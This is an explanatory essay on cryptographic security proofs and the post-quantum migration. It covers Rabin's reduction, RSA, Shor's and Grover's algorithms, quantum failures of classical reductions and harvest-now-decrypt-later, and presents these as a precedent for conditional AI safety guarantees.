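# The post-quantum migration as a precedent for guarantees that fail when adversaries grow more capable

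## What does it mean to prove an encryption scheme secure?

Public-key cryptography lets two parties who have never met exchange secrets and sign documents over a network that anyone may be watching. Web browsing, card payments and software updates all depend on it. Most of today's schemes rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers or of a related problem, the discrete logarithm, and cryptographers have backed many of them with mathematical proofs of security. Those proofs assume an attacker with an ordinary computer. An algorithm that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994 would let a large quantum computer solve both problems quickly. Governments and companies are now replacing the affected schemes before anyone has built such a machine, a process called the post-quantum migration. It is relevant to AI safety because many arguments that AI systems are safe also assume that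 an attacker's abilities, or the AI system's own, stay below some level. The lessons it offers for those arguments depend on what the cryptographers' proofs established.

### Public-key encryption and signatures

In older cryptography, the sender and recipient share one secret key, which must first reach them by courier or some other safe channel. *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*, the 1978 paper by Rivest, Shamir and Adleman that introduced the RSA scheme, replaces the shared key with a pair. The recipient publishes an encryption key and keeps the matching decryption key private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it, and publishing the public key does not in practice reveal the private one. The owner can also sign a message by applying the private key to it, and anyone can check the signature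 with the public key.

The public key determines the private key, so an attacker with unlimited time could try every private key until one fits. No public-key scheme is therefore secure against every attacker, and a proof of security has to begin by stating which attackers it covers.

### The parts of a security proof

*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) lists four components of a provable-security result: a precise description of the protocol, a definition of the adversary and its goal, a set of explicit assumptions, and the proof that connects them.

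Cryptographers usually define the goal as a game. In the standard game for encryption, a referee generates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one. The attacker picks two messages of equal length. The referee flips a coin to choose one, encrypts it and returns the ciphertext, and the attacker must tell which message it contains. Random guessing wins half the time, so cryptographers measure the attacker's success by how far its chance of winning exceeds one half.

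This standard is deliberately strict. An attacker who can learn even one fact about a message, such as whether a bid is above a million dollars, can choose two messages that differ in that fact and win. Some schemes that look sound also fail. If the same message always produces the same ciphertext, the attacker can encrypt both candidates with the public key and see which result matches the ciphertext it was given. Textbook RSA fails this way, which is why practical versions mix random padding into the message. In the game for signatures, the attacker sees signatures on messages of its own choice and must then forge one on a new message.

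The next component is the adversary model, a list of what the attacker can compute, see and do. In the basic encryption game, the attacker sees only the public key and the ciphertext. A stricter version also lets it submit other ciphertexts and receive their decryptions, as attackers who can probe a live server sometimes do. The attacker's computation is usually limited to *probabilistic polynomial time*. Its algorithm may flip coins, and its running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the security parameter κ, which is roughly the length of the key. Doubling κ makes an attack that takes κ³ steps eight times slower, but it squares the number of steps in an attack that takes 2^κ. A scheme is secure if every polynomial-time attacker's chance of success is negligible, meaning that it eventually drops below 1/κ^c for every constant c.

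The proof also needs a hardness assumption, an unproved claim that no attacker within the adversary model can solve some mathematical problem with a feasible amount of computation. *Breaking RSA Generically is Equivalent to Factoring* (Aggarwal and Maurer, 2009) states the assumption for factoring, that no probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm, given a product N of two primes, finds a factor with non-negligible probability. N must be drawn at random, because for any single N there exists a program with the factors written into it. Nobody has proved this assumption, and a proof would also settle the open question of whether P equals NP. The evidence for it is that many capable people have looked for a fast factoring method and not found one.

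A reduction joins the pieces. It is a proof that any attacker who wins the game could serve as a subroutine in a program that solves the hard problem. If the problem really is hard, no such attacker exists.

### Rabin's reduction from factoring

One of the earliest examples, and one of the easiest to follow, comes from *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization* (Rabin, 1979). Its public key is a number n = p·q, the product of two large primes that the owner keeps private. In the scheme's simplest form, encrypting a message x means squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by n. (Rabin's own function is x(x+b) for a published number b, but completing the square turns one into the other.) Decrypting means taking a square root modulo n, which the owner can do easily by taking roots modulo p and q separately and combining them.

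A typical square has four roots modulo n, two choices of sign modulo p times two modulo q. The whole proof turns on this. Suppose somebody has an algorithm that recovers plaintexts, so that given any square it returns one of the four roots. Here is how to factor n with it:

1. Pick a random number k and compute m = k² mod n.
2. Give m to the algorithm and receive a root k₁.
3. Compute the greatest common divisor of k − k₁ and n.

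The algorithm receives only m, so the root k₁ it returns cannot depend on which of the four roots the factorer started from. With probability one half, k₁ agrees with k modulo one of the primes and differs in sign modulo the other. Then k − k₁ is a multiple of one prime but not the other, so the greatest common divisor of k − k₁ and n is a prime factor of n.

For example, if n = 77 and k = 10, then k² = 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. The four square roots of 23 modulo 77 are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the algorithm returns 45, the difference from 10 is 35, and the greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7. If it returns 32, the difference is 22 and the factor is 11. The answers 10 and 67 do not reveal a factor, so the factorer tries again with a new k. On average, two tries are enough. If the algorithm takes F(n) steps, factoring takes an expected 2F(n) + 2 log₂ n steps.

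Rabin then extended the result to attackers who can break the scheme only some of the time. Such attackers are still dangerous, because a forger could search by computer for useful payment instructions until one turned up that was easy to sign. Rabin showed that an algorithm that succeeds on only a fraction 1/e of all squares can still be used to factor n, in an expected 2eF(n) + 2 log₂ n steps, where F(n) is the number of steps in a single run. If the algorithm works one time in a thousand, factoring takes about two thousand times as many steps as a single run. So if factoring is infeasible, no practical algorithm can decrypt more than a tiny fraction of ciphertexts. Rabin believed this was the first proved result of its kind.

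The theorem covers only the recovery of whole plaintexts. The bare squaring function would still fail the two-message game described above, because it always encrypts a message in the same way. A larger gap appears if the attacker can get the owner to take square roots of numbers the attacker has chosen. The attacker can then recover the key by following the three steps of Rabin's proof, with the owner in place of the algorithm. Rabin saw this danger for signatures. In his scheme, the signer adds a random suffix to each message and hashes the result before taking the root. With a 60-bit suffix, for instance, the attacker has no effective control over the number whose root is returned.

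### Why RSA has no such proof

RSA also uses a modulus N = p·q, but it encrypts x as x^e mod N, where the exponent e has no factor in common with (p−1)(q−1). Anyone who can factor N can decrypt, but Rabin pointed out at the time that nobody knew whether decrypting required factoring N.

His trick fails here because the condition on e makes each ciphertext correspond to exactly one plaintext. A factorer who picks k, computes k^e and asks for the root gets k back and learns nothing.

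The evidence on whether breaking RSA is as hard as factoring is mixed. In *Breaking RSA May Not Be Equivalent to Factoring* (1998), Boneh and Venkatesan studied reductions for RSA with small exponents, such as 3, that use only arithmetic operations and consult the RSA-breaking algorithm only a few times. They argued that any such reduction could be rewritten as a factoring algorithm that doesn't need the RSA-breaker, so a proof of equivalence along these lines would itself provide a fast way to factor. They stressed that this exposes no weakness in RSA, because breaking it may be easier than factoring and still be far too hard for anyone to do. Aggarwal and Maurer found evidence for equivalence. They showed that any efficient attack on RSA yields an efficient way to factor N if the attack only adds, subtracts, multiplies, divides and tests for equality, without looking at the digits of the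 numbers. The two results are compatible because the first restricts the reductions, while the second restricts the attacks.

*RSA+* (2023), a preprint that proposes a modified scheme, describes the general question as still open. A footnote in it points out an apparent gap in Boneh and Venkatesan's proof, which assumes that certain polynomials never factor modulo a prime. This step is sound for cube roots but can fail for seventh roots. Modulo 23, for example, the polynomial in question splits into two cubics. A security proof can therefore contain mistakes even when it appears in a well-known paper.

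In practice, cryptographers who prove an RSA-based scheme secure assume directly that taking e-th roots modulo N is hard. This *RSA assumption* is at least as strong as the factoring assumption. It may be stronger, and therefore riskier, because there might be a way to take e-th roots without factoring N.

### Asymptotic and concrete security

Security against polynomial-time attackers is asymptotic. It describes what happens as keys grow without limit, so it does not establish whether a 2,048-bit key is secure. For a key of κ bits, an attack that takes κ^50 steps counts as efficient and one that takes 2^(κ/1000) steps does not, even though at κ = 2,048 the first takes about 2^550 steps and the second about four.

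Concrete security replaces the asymptotic terms with numbers. In the version that Koblitz and Menezes describe, the attacker has time t, may make q queries, and tries to win the two-message game with probability at least 1/2 + ε. Practitioners summarize this as *bits of security*. A scheme has b bits if the best attack takes about 2^b operations, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work.

Concrete figures also show how much strength survives the reduction. Rabin's reduction is what cryptographers call tight, meaning that it loses very little. Suppose that factoring a 2,048-bit modulus takes 2^112 steps, the usual estimate. By his theorem, an attacker who succeeds on one square in a thousand then needs at least about 2^101 steps. Almost all of the eleven-bit difference comes from the attacker's low success rate.

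Other reductions are loose. Suppose a signature service has 2^30 users, about a billion, each with a separate key, and an attacker wins by forging any one user's signature. A common style of reduction plants the hard problem in the key of one user, picked at random, and yields a solution only if the attacker forges that user's signature, which happens about once in 2^30 attempts. If the underlying problem takes 2^112 steps, the theorem rules out only attackers who use fewer than about 2^82. The proof therefore guarantees 30 fewer bits of security, although nobody has found an attack that exploits the difference. The designer can choose longer keys, so that the underlying problem takes 2^142 steps, or keep the short keys and accept that the proof no longer covers them at full strength. Koblitz and Menezes argue that some published gaps are large enough to make the guarantee meaningless at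 practical key sizes.

### The one-time pad

One classical scheme, the one-time pad, is secure no matter how much computing power the attacker has. The sender and recipient share a key, a random string of bits as long as the message. The sender flips each message bit where the key has a 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. The recipient repeats the operation to recover the message.

Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts the ciphertext 1101. The message could be 1011, encrypted with the key 0110, or 0000, encrypted with the key 1101. Every four-bit message fits exactly one key, and all the keys are equally likely, so the ciphertext gives no reason to prefer one message to another. Trying every key does not help, because it only produces a list of every possible message. This is called information-theoretic security, and it holds however much computing power the attacker has.

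Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that any scheme with perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages. With fewer, an attacker could decrypt the ciphertext under every key and rule out every message that did not appear. The one-time pad also needs a new key for each message. If two messages share a key, combining the two ciphertexts cancels the key and leaves the two messages combined with each other, which is often enough to recover both. The parties must also deliver the key in secret, which is the problem public-key cryptography was meant to remove. The one-time pad's guarantee depends on these conditions, but they concern what its users do, and no advance in mathematics or computing can make them fail.

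### The dispute over "provable security"

Everywhere else, security depends on assumptions about the attacker, and cryptographers have argued, at times bitterly, about whether "proof" is the right word. In *Another look at "provable security"*, Koblitz and Menezes (2007) held that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography and leads to confusing and misleading papers. In their 2019 survey, they call "provable security" an oxymoron. They prefer the word "argument" because, to an outsider, "proof" suggests complete certainty and something so technical that only specialists should try to question it.

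*Another Look at Security Definitions* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2011) complains that elegant definitions leave out many kinds of real attack. In other cases, the system that was proved secure differs from the one that is sold. Bluetooth devices pair by agreeing on a secret key and then each showing a six-digit number, which the owner compares. In 2009 the cryptographer Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this procedure was secure. Nine years later Biham and Neumann broke it. During pairing, each device sends the other a point on a curve, with an x and a y coordinate, but the six-digit number depends only on the x coordinates. An attacker in the middle could set y to zero without changing the number on either display, and with probability one quarter both devices then ended up with the key zero. Lindell's proof had treated each point as a single abstract object and included all of it in the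 check. The attack fails against that protocol, but the devices ran a different one.

Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, responded to the first of these papers after it had appeared online but before it reached print. His *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2006) called its claims "utterly wrong" and its attitude reactionary. He also made a serious argument that the designer's intuition is worth little, because an attacker acts after the designer has finished and will look for situations the designer never imagined. In his view, the only justifiable assumptions about an attacker concern its computing ability. He concluded that practice should rest on clearly defined goals, clearly defined assumptions, and a rigorous proof that the goals are met if the assumptions hold.

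Goldreich argues for deriving a system's security from simpler assumptions, rather than assuming that the whole system is secure, because some assumptions are easier to judge than others. Many people can understand and attack the claim that a simple function is hard to reverse, but not the claim that a complicated protocol meets a complicated specification. His example is zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. The reason to believe that hard problems can have such proofs, contrary to intuition, is that this follows from the much simpler assumption that some processes that are easy to carry out are hard to reverse. On his account, a security proof is valuable because it shows exactly which assumption to test.

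Goldreich also dislikes the term "provable security", but because he thinks the adjective adds nothing. Koblitz and Menezes grant that proofs impose discipline and rule out whole categories of attack, which lets testers concentrate on the rest. Both sides accept that the guarantees are conditional, and they disagree largely about what readers may conclude from them. Goldreich seems right about the logic, since a vague assumption is harder to check than a clear one and dropping the proof would not remove any assumption. But the Bluetooth case shows that a rigorous derivation from clear assumptions can still leave a product open to attack, because the derivation does not check that the product matches the description.

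A definition of security can be rigorous and still mean nothing. In *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010), the computer scientist Richard Lipton conceded that Koblitz had made some serious points, and recalled a colleague with a formula that supposedly captured the security of an operating system. Lipton showed him that every function satisfied it. The colleague was unperturbed and said they would have to find another formula to prove.

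### The general form of a conditional guarantee

With the details of particular schemes stripped away, the results above share one form:

> For every attacker in class C, the chance of success is at most ε, provided that assumption H holds.

An attacker succeeds by winning a stated game. If random guessing would win half the time, ε is the margin above one half. For Rabin's scheme, C contains the algorithms that are given only the public key and run for at most t steps. Success means finding a square root of a random square, and H is the claim that no algorithm factors n in an expected 2t/ε + 2 log₂ n steps or fewer. For the one-time pad, C contains every attacker, ε is zero, and H is the condition that the key is random, secret and used once.

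A correct proof establishes the conditional as a whole. It does not establish H or bound the success of an attacker outside C. Anyone who relies on the scheme has to judge from other evidence whether H is true and whether the attackers they will face belong to C.

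## How did Shor's algorithm break schemes whose proofs were correct?

The proofs behind factoring-based schemes cover attackers who compute in polynomial time, but do not specify what kind of machine they use. Theorists left this out because they believed that an ordinary computer can simulate any physical computing device with at most a polynomial slowdown. Shor calls this principle the quantitative Church's thesis in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*. If it is true, a problem that is infeasible on an ordinary computer is infeasible on every machine anyone could build. Computer scientists accepted the thesis without a proof because every proposed counterexample had failed, but most of these relied on classical mechanics, and Shor pointed out that the universe is quantum mechanical.

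An early sign of trouble came in 1982, four years after the RSA paper, when the physicist Richard Feynman suggested that a computer built on quantum principles might outperform an ordinary one. By early 1994, theorists had found problems that a quantum computer could solve quickly and an ordinary one could not, but the problems involved black-box functions and had no practical use. One of them, devised by Daniel Simon, inspired Shor's work on factoring and discrete logarithms. Shor presented his algorithms that November, when nobody knew how to build a quantum computer.

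### From factoring to finding a period

Most of Shor's factoring method runs on an ordinary computer. To factor N, the method uses a random number a that shares no factor with N. The remainders that a, a², a³ and so on leave when divided by N eventually reach 1 and then repeat. The number of steps to reach 1 is the period, r.

For N = 15 and a = 7, the powers of 7 leave remainders 7, 4, 13 and 1 when divided by 15, and then repeat, so the period is 4 and 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. Because the period is even, 7⁴ − 1 splits into (7² − 1)(7² + 1). Modulo 15, these two terms are 3 and 5, the prime factors of 15. In general, the greatest common divisor of a^(r/2) − 1 and N, where r is the period, is a factor of N.

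Both 1 and a^(r/2) are square roots of 1 modulo N, and two square roots of the same number usually yield a factor of N. Rabin's proof used the same idea. The method fails if r is odd or if a^(r/2) leaves the remainder N − 1 when divided by N. For example, if N = 15 and a = 14, the period r is 2 and a^(r/2) is 14, which is N − 1, so the method finds no factor. When N is the product of two odd primes, a random a works at least half the time.

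This reduction dates from 1976 but was of little use to attackers, because nobody knew a fast way to find r. For a 2,048-bit modulus, the period can be hundreds of digits long, so stepping through the powers one by one is infeasible.

### How a quantum computer finds the period

An eight-bit register in an ordinary computer holds one number from 0 to 255, while a register of eight quantum bits, or qubits, can be in a superposition of all 256. Each number has an amplitude, which one can picture as an arrow with a length and a direction. Measuring the register returns a single number, with a probability equal to the square of its arrow's length, and destroys the superposition. The algorithm therefore has to make the arrows for useless answers cancel before the measurement, because a quantum computer cannot try every answer at once and read off the right one.

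For N = 15 the procedure needs a first register of eight qubits, because 256 is the power of two between N² and 2N². It has five steps:

1. Put the first register into an equal superposition of every x from 0 to 255.
2. Compute 7^x mod 15 in a second register. One run of this computation acts on the whole superposition, so the two registers now hold all 256 pairs of x and 7^x mod 15.
3. Measure the second register. If the result is 4, the first register keeps only those x for which 7^x leaves the remainder 4, namely 2, 6, 10 and so on up to 254.
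4. Apply the quantum Fourier transform to the first register.
5. Measure the first register. The result is 0, 64, 128 or 192, each with probability one quarter.

(Shor's version measures both registers at the end. The probabilities are the same, but the early measurement makes the process easier to follow.)

After step 3 the remaining numbers are spaced four apart, so the register already contains the period. But a measurement at that point would return just one of them, and the next run might leave 3, 7, 11 and so on instead, so the results would look random. The Fourier transform removes the effect of the starting point. For each possible output c, it takes 64 arrows, one for each remaining x, turns each through xc/256 of a full circle, and adds them up. Each arrow is therefore turned c/64 of a circle further than the one before. If c is a multiple of 64, that is a whole number of turns,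 so the arrows line up and reinforce each other. For every other c, they spread evenly around the circle and cancel. A different starting point rotates all the arrows together, which doesn't change the length of their sum.

Dividing the result by 256 gives 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. The denominator of 1/4 or 3/4 is the period. The fraction 1/2 suggests a period of 2, but a quick check rules that out, and trying small multiples of 2 then gives 4. A result of 0 is useless and requires another run.

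This example is simpler than most because 4 divides 256 exactly. Shor's illustration has a period of 10, which arises when factoring 33 with a = 5. The likely outputs lie close to multiples of 25.6. For instance, an output of 77 gives 77/256, or about 0.301, and the nearest fraction with a small denominator is 3/10. An ordinary computer can find such fractions quickly, even for very large numbers.

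The number of quantum steps in Shor's algorithm grows roughly as (log N)² · log log N · log log log N. The best known classical method for factoring large numbers, the number field sieve, takes about exp(c · (log N)^(1/3) · (log log N)^(2/3)) steps, where c is about 1.92. By these formulas, going from a 2,048-bit to a 4,096-bit modulus multiplies the sieve's work by about 2^40, or a trillion, and the work of Shor's algorithm by a little more than four.

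### Discrete logarithms and elliptic curves

In the discrete logarithm problem, the attacker knows a prime p and two numbers g and y, and must find the exponent s such that g^s leaves the remainder y when divided by p. For example, 3³ = 27 leaves the remainder 6 when divided by 7, so the discrete logarithm of 6 to the base 3, modulo 7, is 3.

Shor's algorithm for this problem computes g^a · y^(−b) for a superposition of pairs (a, b). The value stays the same whenever a increases by the secret exponent s and b increases by 1, because the extra factors g^s and y^(−1) cancel. This two-dimensional repeating pattern depends on s, so Fourier transforms on both registers reveal s.

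Elliptic-curve cryptography replaces numbers modulo p with points on a curve and a rule for combining two points into a third. Designers like it because the number field sieve does not work on well-chosen curves, so a 256-bit curve is about as strong against ordinary computers as a 3,072-bit RSA key. But Shor noted that his algorithm requires only that the attacker know how many elements the generator g produces and be able to multiply and invert elements quickly. Points on an elliptic curve meet both conditions. One machine could therefore break all the schemes that had seemed to be alternatives to one another.

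### Which part of the guarantee failed

Rabin's theorem is still correct after Shor's algorithm. An algorithm that takes square roots modulo n still yields one that factors n. The factoring assumption, as cryptographers had written it, may well be true too, since it concerns algorithms for ordinary computers and nobody has found a fast one. But a guarantee of this kind covers only attackers in a class C, provided that an assumption H holds, which here is the factoring assumption. An attacker with a large quantum computer is not in C, so the theorem does not limit that attacker's success.

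One could widen C to include quantum algorithms. Rabin's reduction would still work, because it runs the attacker on a fresh input each time and uses only the answers. But H would then have to be the claim that no quantum algorithm factors quickly, which Shor's algorithm disproves. The theorem would still be true, but it would rest on a false assumption. With either definition of C, users lose their protection even though the proof is correct.

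The mistake was to assume that "every efficient algorithm" in the theorem meant "every attacker we might face". Checking the proofs more carefully would not have helped, because that assumption depended on physics. Computer scientists, Shor wrote, "have tended to forget that computation is dependent on the laws of physics". He acknowledged that an undiscovered fast factoring method for ordinary computers might exist. In that case, the quantitative Church's thesis could still be true, and RSA would be insecure for a different reason.

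### RSA-129 and growth within the class

Attackers can also become much stronger while staying inside C, by using more computers or better algorithms. In 1977, RSA's inventors offered $100 in Martin Gardner's Scientific American column to anyone who could read a message encrypted with a 129-digit modulus, later known as RSA-129. According to Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*, Rivest estimated that decrypting it would take 40 quadrillion years with the technology of the day.

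A team of volunteers factored N in 1994, a few months before Shor presented his algorithm. *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, by Atkins, Graff and colleagues, describes how they did it, and its title is the decrypted message. They used the quadratic sieve, which searches for two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder modulo N and then takes a greatest common divisor, as in Rabin's proof. About 600 people contributed time on more than 1,600 machines over almost 220 days. A supercomputer then spent 45 hours combining the results. The first three combinations did not yield the factors, but on 2 April the fourth produced two primes, of 64 and 65 digits.

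Atkins and colleagues also looked into Rivest's famous estimate. He had made it for a 125-digit number, assuming the best algorithm then known and an imaginary computer that could multiply two such numbers modulo a third in a nanosecond. He could not remember how he had calculated it. They suspected that he had miscounted the zeros and that it should have been 4 quadrillion years. The larger error came from assuming that algorithms would not improve. On the same imaginary computer, a factoring method invented after the estimate would probably have factored the 129-digit number in about two months, 240 quadrillion times faster than he had estimated.

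RSA remained usable even though the 1977 estimate was badly wrong, because the estimate concerned only one key length and the attacker's work still grew much faster than the user's as keys became longer. Doubling the length of a key makes RSA decryption roughly eight times slower but increases the attacker's work a trillionfold. Users could therefore stay ahead by moving to longer keys in time. Atkins and colleagues warned that the 512-bit keys then in common use were vulnerable to any organization willing to spend a few million dollars and wait a few months. Given the error in the 1977 estimate, they thought it better not to make firm predictions about such keys. The mathematician Cook reports in *Looking back at Martin Gardner’s RSA article* that a programmer, Nat McHugh, factored RSA-129 again in 2015, in 47 minutes on rented cloud processors. The 2,048-bit moduli common today have 617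 digits, compared with 129 for RSA-129.

### Why longer keys do not stop Shor's algorithm

Longer keys add very little protection against Shor's algorithm, because the attacker's work and the user's work grow at similar rates. Shor speculated that, for large enough keys, breaking RSA might become faster than encrypting with it if a quantum computer could also speed up multiplication.

In 2017, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein and colleagues described a proposal called post-quantum RSA and calculated that its keys would have to be about a terabyte long to resist Shor's algorithm. The mathematician Cook (2025) reports in *Post-quantum RSA with gargantuan keys* that Bernstein does not seriously recommend this and that the calculation shows how impractical the remedy would be. Downloading a single public key at 100 megabits per second would take 22 hours. A terabyte is about 2^43 bits, so Shor's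 formula, ignoring constant factors, gives an attack of roughly 2^94 steps. A 2,048-bit key, which is four billion times shorter, provides more protection than that against an ordinary computer.

The defender can revise the parameters and keep the scheme when attackers improve within the class, as they did with RSA-129. But if attackers leave the class, as with Shor's algorithm, and can break the scheme in polynomial time, no practical choice of parameters restores the defender's advantage, and the defender needs a different hard problem.

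### Symmetric ciphers and Grover's algorithm

A quantum computer does not have this effect on every scheme. Symmetric ciphers, in which both parties share one secret key, encrypt most of the data on the internet once a public-key scheme has established the key. Designers build these ciphers to scramble data without any simple algebraic pattern, and nobody has found a period in them that would expose the key. The best general quantum attack is Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm. An ordinary computer searching K possible keys tries about K/2 on average, while Grover's algorithm needs about 0.79√K evaluations of the cipher.

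For a cipher with a two-bit key, Grover's search algorithm starts with a superposition of the four possible keys, each with amplitude 1/2. It tests them all in superposition and reverses the sign of the correct key's amplitude, which becomes −1/2. The average of the four amplitudes is now 1/4. The algorithm then reflects every amplitude about this average, so an amplitude z becomes 1/2 − z. The wrong keys' amplitudes become 0 and the correct key's becomes 1, so a measurement finds the correct key with certainty. When the number of keys, K, is large, each round raises the correct key's amplitude only slightly, so the search takes about √K rounds.

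Grover's algorithm cuts the search for a 128-bit key from about 2^128 steps to about 2^64. Even at one cipher evaluation per nanosecond, a very optimistic rate, a single machine would need more than 450 years, and a million machines would make the search only a thousand times faster. Users who want more margin can switch to 256-bit keys, which raise the quantum attack to about 2^128 steps. Charles Bennett and colleagues proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better than Grover's if it treats the cipher as a black box. Symmetric encryption still rests on an assumption, because the proof does not exclude an attack that exploits the inner workings of a particular cipher.

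The effect of doubling the key length shows why the symmetric schemes survived:

| Change in key length | Extra work for the best known attack on an ordinary computer | Extra work for the best known quantum attack |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2,048 to 4,096 bits | about 2^40 times | 4 to 8 times |
| Elliptic curves, 256 to 512 bits | about 2^128 times | 4 to 8 times |
| Symmetric cipher, 128 to 256 bits | about 2^128 times | about 2^64 times |

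(The range of 4 to 8 depends on how the quantum computer multiplies large numbers.)

In all three rows, a quantum attacker is outside the class of attackers that the original guarantee covered. The guarantee fails in practice only where the new attack removes the exponential or near-exponential growth in the computation needed for an attack, which had protected the user.

### Reductions that fail against quantum attackers

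Replacing factoring with a problem that quantum computers cannot solve may not be enough. *Zero-knowledge proof systems for QMA* (2016) points out that the security proof can break down even if the problem stays hard. A reduction uses the attacker as a subroutine, and some reductions do things to the attacker that are impossible if the attacker is a quantum computer.

One of these is *rewinding*. Suppose a prover knows how to relabel the points of one network diagram, A, to turn it into another, B, and wants to convince a verifier without revealing the relabelling. The prover sends a freshly scrambled copy of A. The verifier flips a coin to decide whether to ask how to turn the copy into A or into B. The answers to both questions about the same copy would together give the secret relabelling. To prove that a successful prover must know the secret, the reduction runs the prover until it has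 sent the copy, saves its state, and gets the answer to one question. It then restores the saved state and gets the answer to the other.

On an ordinary computer, saving a state means copying the memory. But an unknown quantum state cannot be copied, and reading out the first answer can destroy the information needed for the second.

Ambainis, Rosmanis and Unruh (2014), in *Quantum Attacks on Classical Proof Systems*, asked whether this was only an obstacle to proving security or whether the protocols themselves could be insecure. They constructed three-message protocols of the same kind in which a cheating prover holds a superposition of all acceptable question-answer pairs. When a question arrives, the prover uses a variant of Grover's algorithm to extract a matching answer. Extracting it uses up the superposition, so the prover can answer one question but not a second. The verifier accepts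 even though the prover does not know the secret.

They found a similar problem with commitment schemes, which work like sealed envelopes: a sender commits to a value and reveals it later. The usual definition requires that no efficient attacker can open one envelope to two different values. In their example, a quantum attacker can seal an envelope, decide afterwards what it should contain, and open it to that value. The attacker cannot open it to a second value at the same time, so the scheme satisfies the definition while giving almost no protection. The definition was written with ordinary computers in mind and did not capture what people wanted from a commitment.

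These examples depend on oracles, black boxes that both honest parties and attackers can consult. The results rule out a large family of techniques for proving real protocols secure, though Ambainis and colleagues stress that this does not necessarily make those protocols insecure. *Post-Quantum Insecurity from LWE* (Lombardi, Mook and colleagues, 2022) later gave examples without oracles. It uses learning with errors, the problem of recovering a secret from linear equations whose right-hand sides are slightly wrong, which most experts believe is hard for quantum computers. From this problem it constructs encryption and signature schemes that are provably secure against ordinary attackers if the problem is hard, but that a quantum attacker can break. In essence, the schemes reveal their secrets to anyone who passes a test that only a quantum computer can pass. No sensible designer would include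 such a feature, and the examples are not evidence against ordinary lattice schemes, but they show that a classical proof may not hold against quantum attackers even when the underlying problem is hard for them.

Proofs that treat a hash function as a *random oracle* have a different problem. A hash function turns any input into a short, random-looking string. In these proofs, the attacker must submit each input to a black box, which returns a random output. The reduction can read the inputs and insert the hard problem into one of the outputs. If the attacker makes q queries, the attack relies on that output with probability about 1/q, which is enough for the proof to work.

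In practice the hash function is public, so a quantum attacker can run it on a superposition of inputs. Boneh, Dagdelen and colleagues (2010) therefore argued in *Random Oracles in a Quantum World* that proofs should allow superposition queries to the black box that stands in for the hash function. A single query can then cover exponentially many inputs, so planting the hard problem in one output becomes useless, and queries no longer reveal which input the attacker is interested in. The paper also gives a protocol that is secure against attackers who query one input at a time but insecure against those who can query superpositions. The protocol relies on the speedup Grover's algorithm gives in finding two inputs with the same hash.

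Researchers have since repaired many of the affected proofs. In *Zero-knowledge against quantum attacks*, John Watrous found a form of rewinding that works on quantum attackers and used it to show that the network-diagram protocol still reveals nothing about the secret. In 2014, Ambainis and colleagues listed a related protocol, which proves that two diagrams do not match, as an open problem. *Post-Quantum Zero Knowledge, Revisited* (2021) solved it with a way to extract information from a quantum attacker without disturbing its state. For random oracles, Boneh and colleagues showed that signature proofs carry over if the reduction answers each query independently of earlier ones, and they confirmed that an important lattice-based signature scheme has such a proof.

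No single rule determines which reductions still hold against quantum attackers. *A Note on Quantum Security for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2014) recommends rechecking every component of the classical proof, including the game, the hardness assumption and the reduction. *Constructive Post-Quantum Reductions* (2022) automates part of this work. It gives a general conversion for reductions that fix all their questions to the attacker in advance, provided the underlying problem is non-interactive and has a limited number of valid solutions. Without the limit on solutions, some of these reductions have no constructive quantum counterpart, under a strong assumption that programs can be made unreadable.

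## How soon must the vulnerable schemes be replaced?

No quantum computer today can run Shor's algorithm on a key of practical size. Specialists call a machine that could do so a cryptographically relevant quantum computer. Companies can't safely wait until such a machine is close to replace RSA and elliptic curves for encryption, because an attacker can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it once the machine exists. Waiting could work for signatures if the switch were quick enough.

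### Harvest now, decrypt later

An eavesdropper who taps the connection between a browser and a bank sees the public values the two sides exchange to agree on a secret key, and then the traffic encrypted with that key. The eavesdropper cannot read the traffic today but can store it along with the public values. Years later, the eavesdropper could use a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm to work out the key from those values and decrypt the traffic. This strategy is known as harvest now, decrypt later.

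If the bank switches to post-quantum cryptography in 2030, it protects its conversations from then on, but not the earlier ones, because it cannot reach the eavesdropper's copy.

Many websites already use a technique called forward secrecy, which stops a thief who steals the server's long-term key from using it to read old sessions. The two sides generate fresh temporary keys for each session, usually through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, and delete them afterwards. In the exchange, one side picks a secret exponent s and sends g^s, the other picks t and sends g^t, and both can then compute the shared key g^(st). All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime or on an elliptic curve.

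The eavesdropper has recorded g^s and g^t. Finding s from g^s is the discrete logarithm problem, which Shor's algorithm solves. An attacker with a quantum computer can therefore recover the exponent that the server deleted.

Forward secrecy increases the amount of computation the attack requires. In older systems without it, an attacker who breaks one RSA key can decrypt every session that a server set up with that key. With forward secrecy, the attacker generally has to run Shor's algorithm again for each session. How much this helps depends on how long a run takes, and published estimates range from minutes to years.

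Outsiders cannot easily tell how much harvesting goes on, because someone can copy traffic without leaving a trace. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their migration. It warned, as quoted by Business Standard, that "Adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available." The NSA is well placed to know, but in the quoted sentence it does not name an adversary or describe an incident.

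There is better public evidence that intelligence agencies keep traffic they cannot yet read. Rules that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 allowed the NSA to retain encrypted communications for as long as they might be useful for codebreaking. Old intercepts have also proved valuable. American codebreakers kept working until 1980 on Soviet telegrams sent in the 1940s, which they could attack because the senders had reused pages of their one-time pads. It seems reasonable to assume that well-funded agencies store some encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it with a quantum computer. Nobody has shown publicly how much they store or whose it is.

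### Why signatures are different

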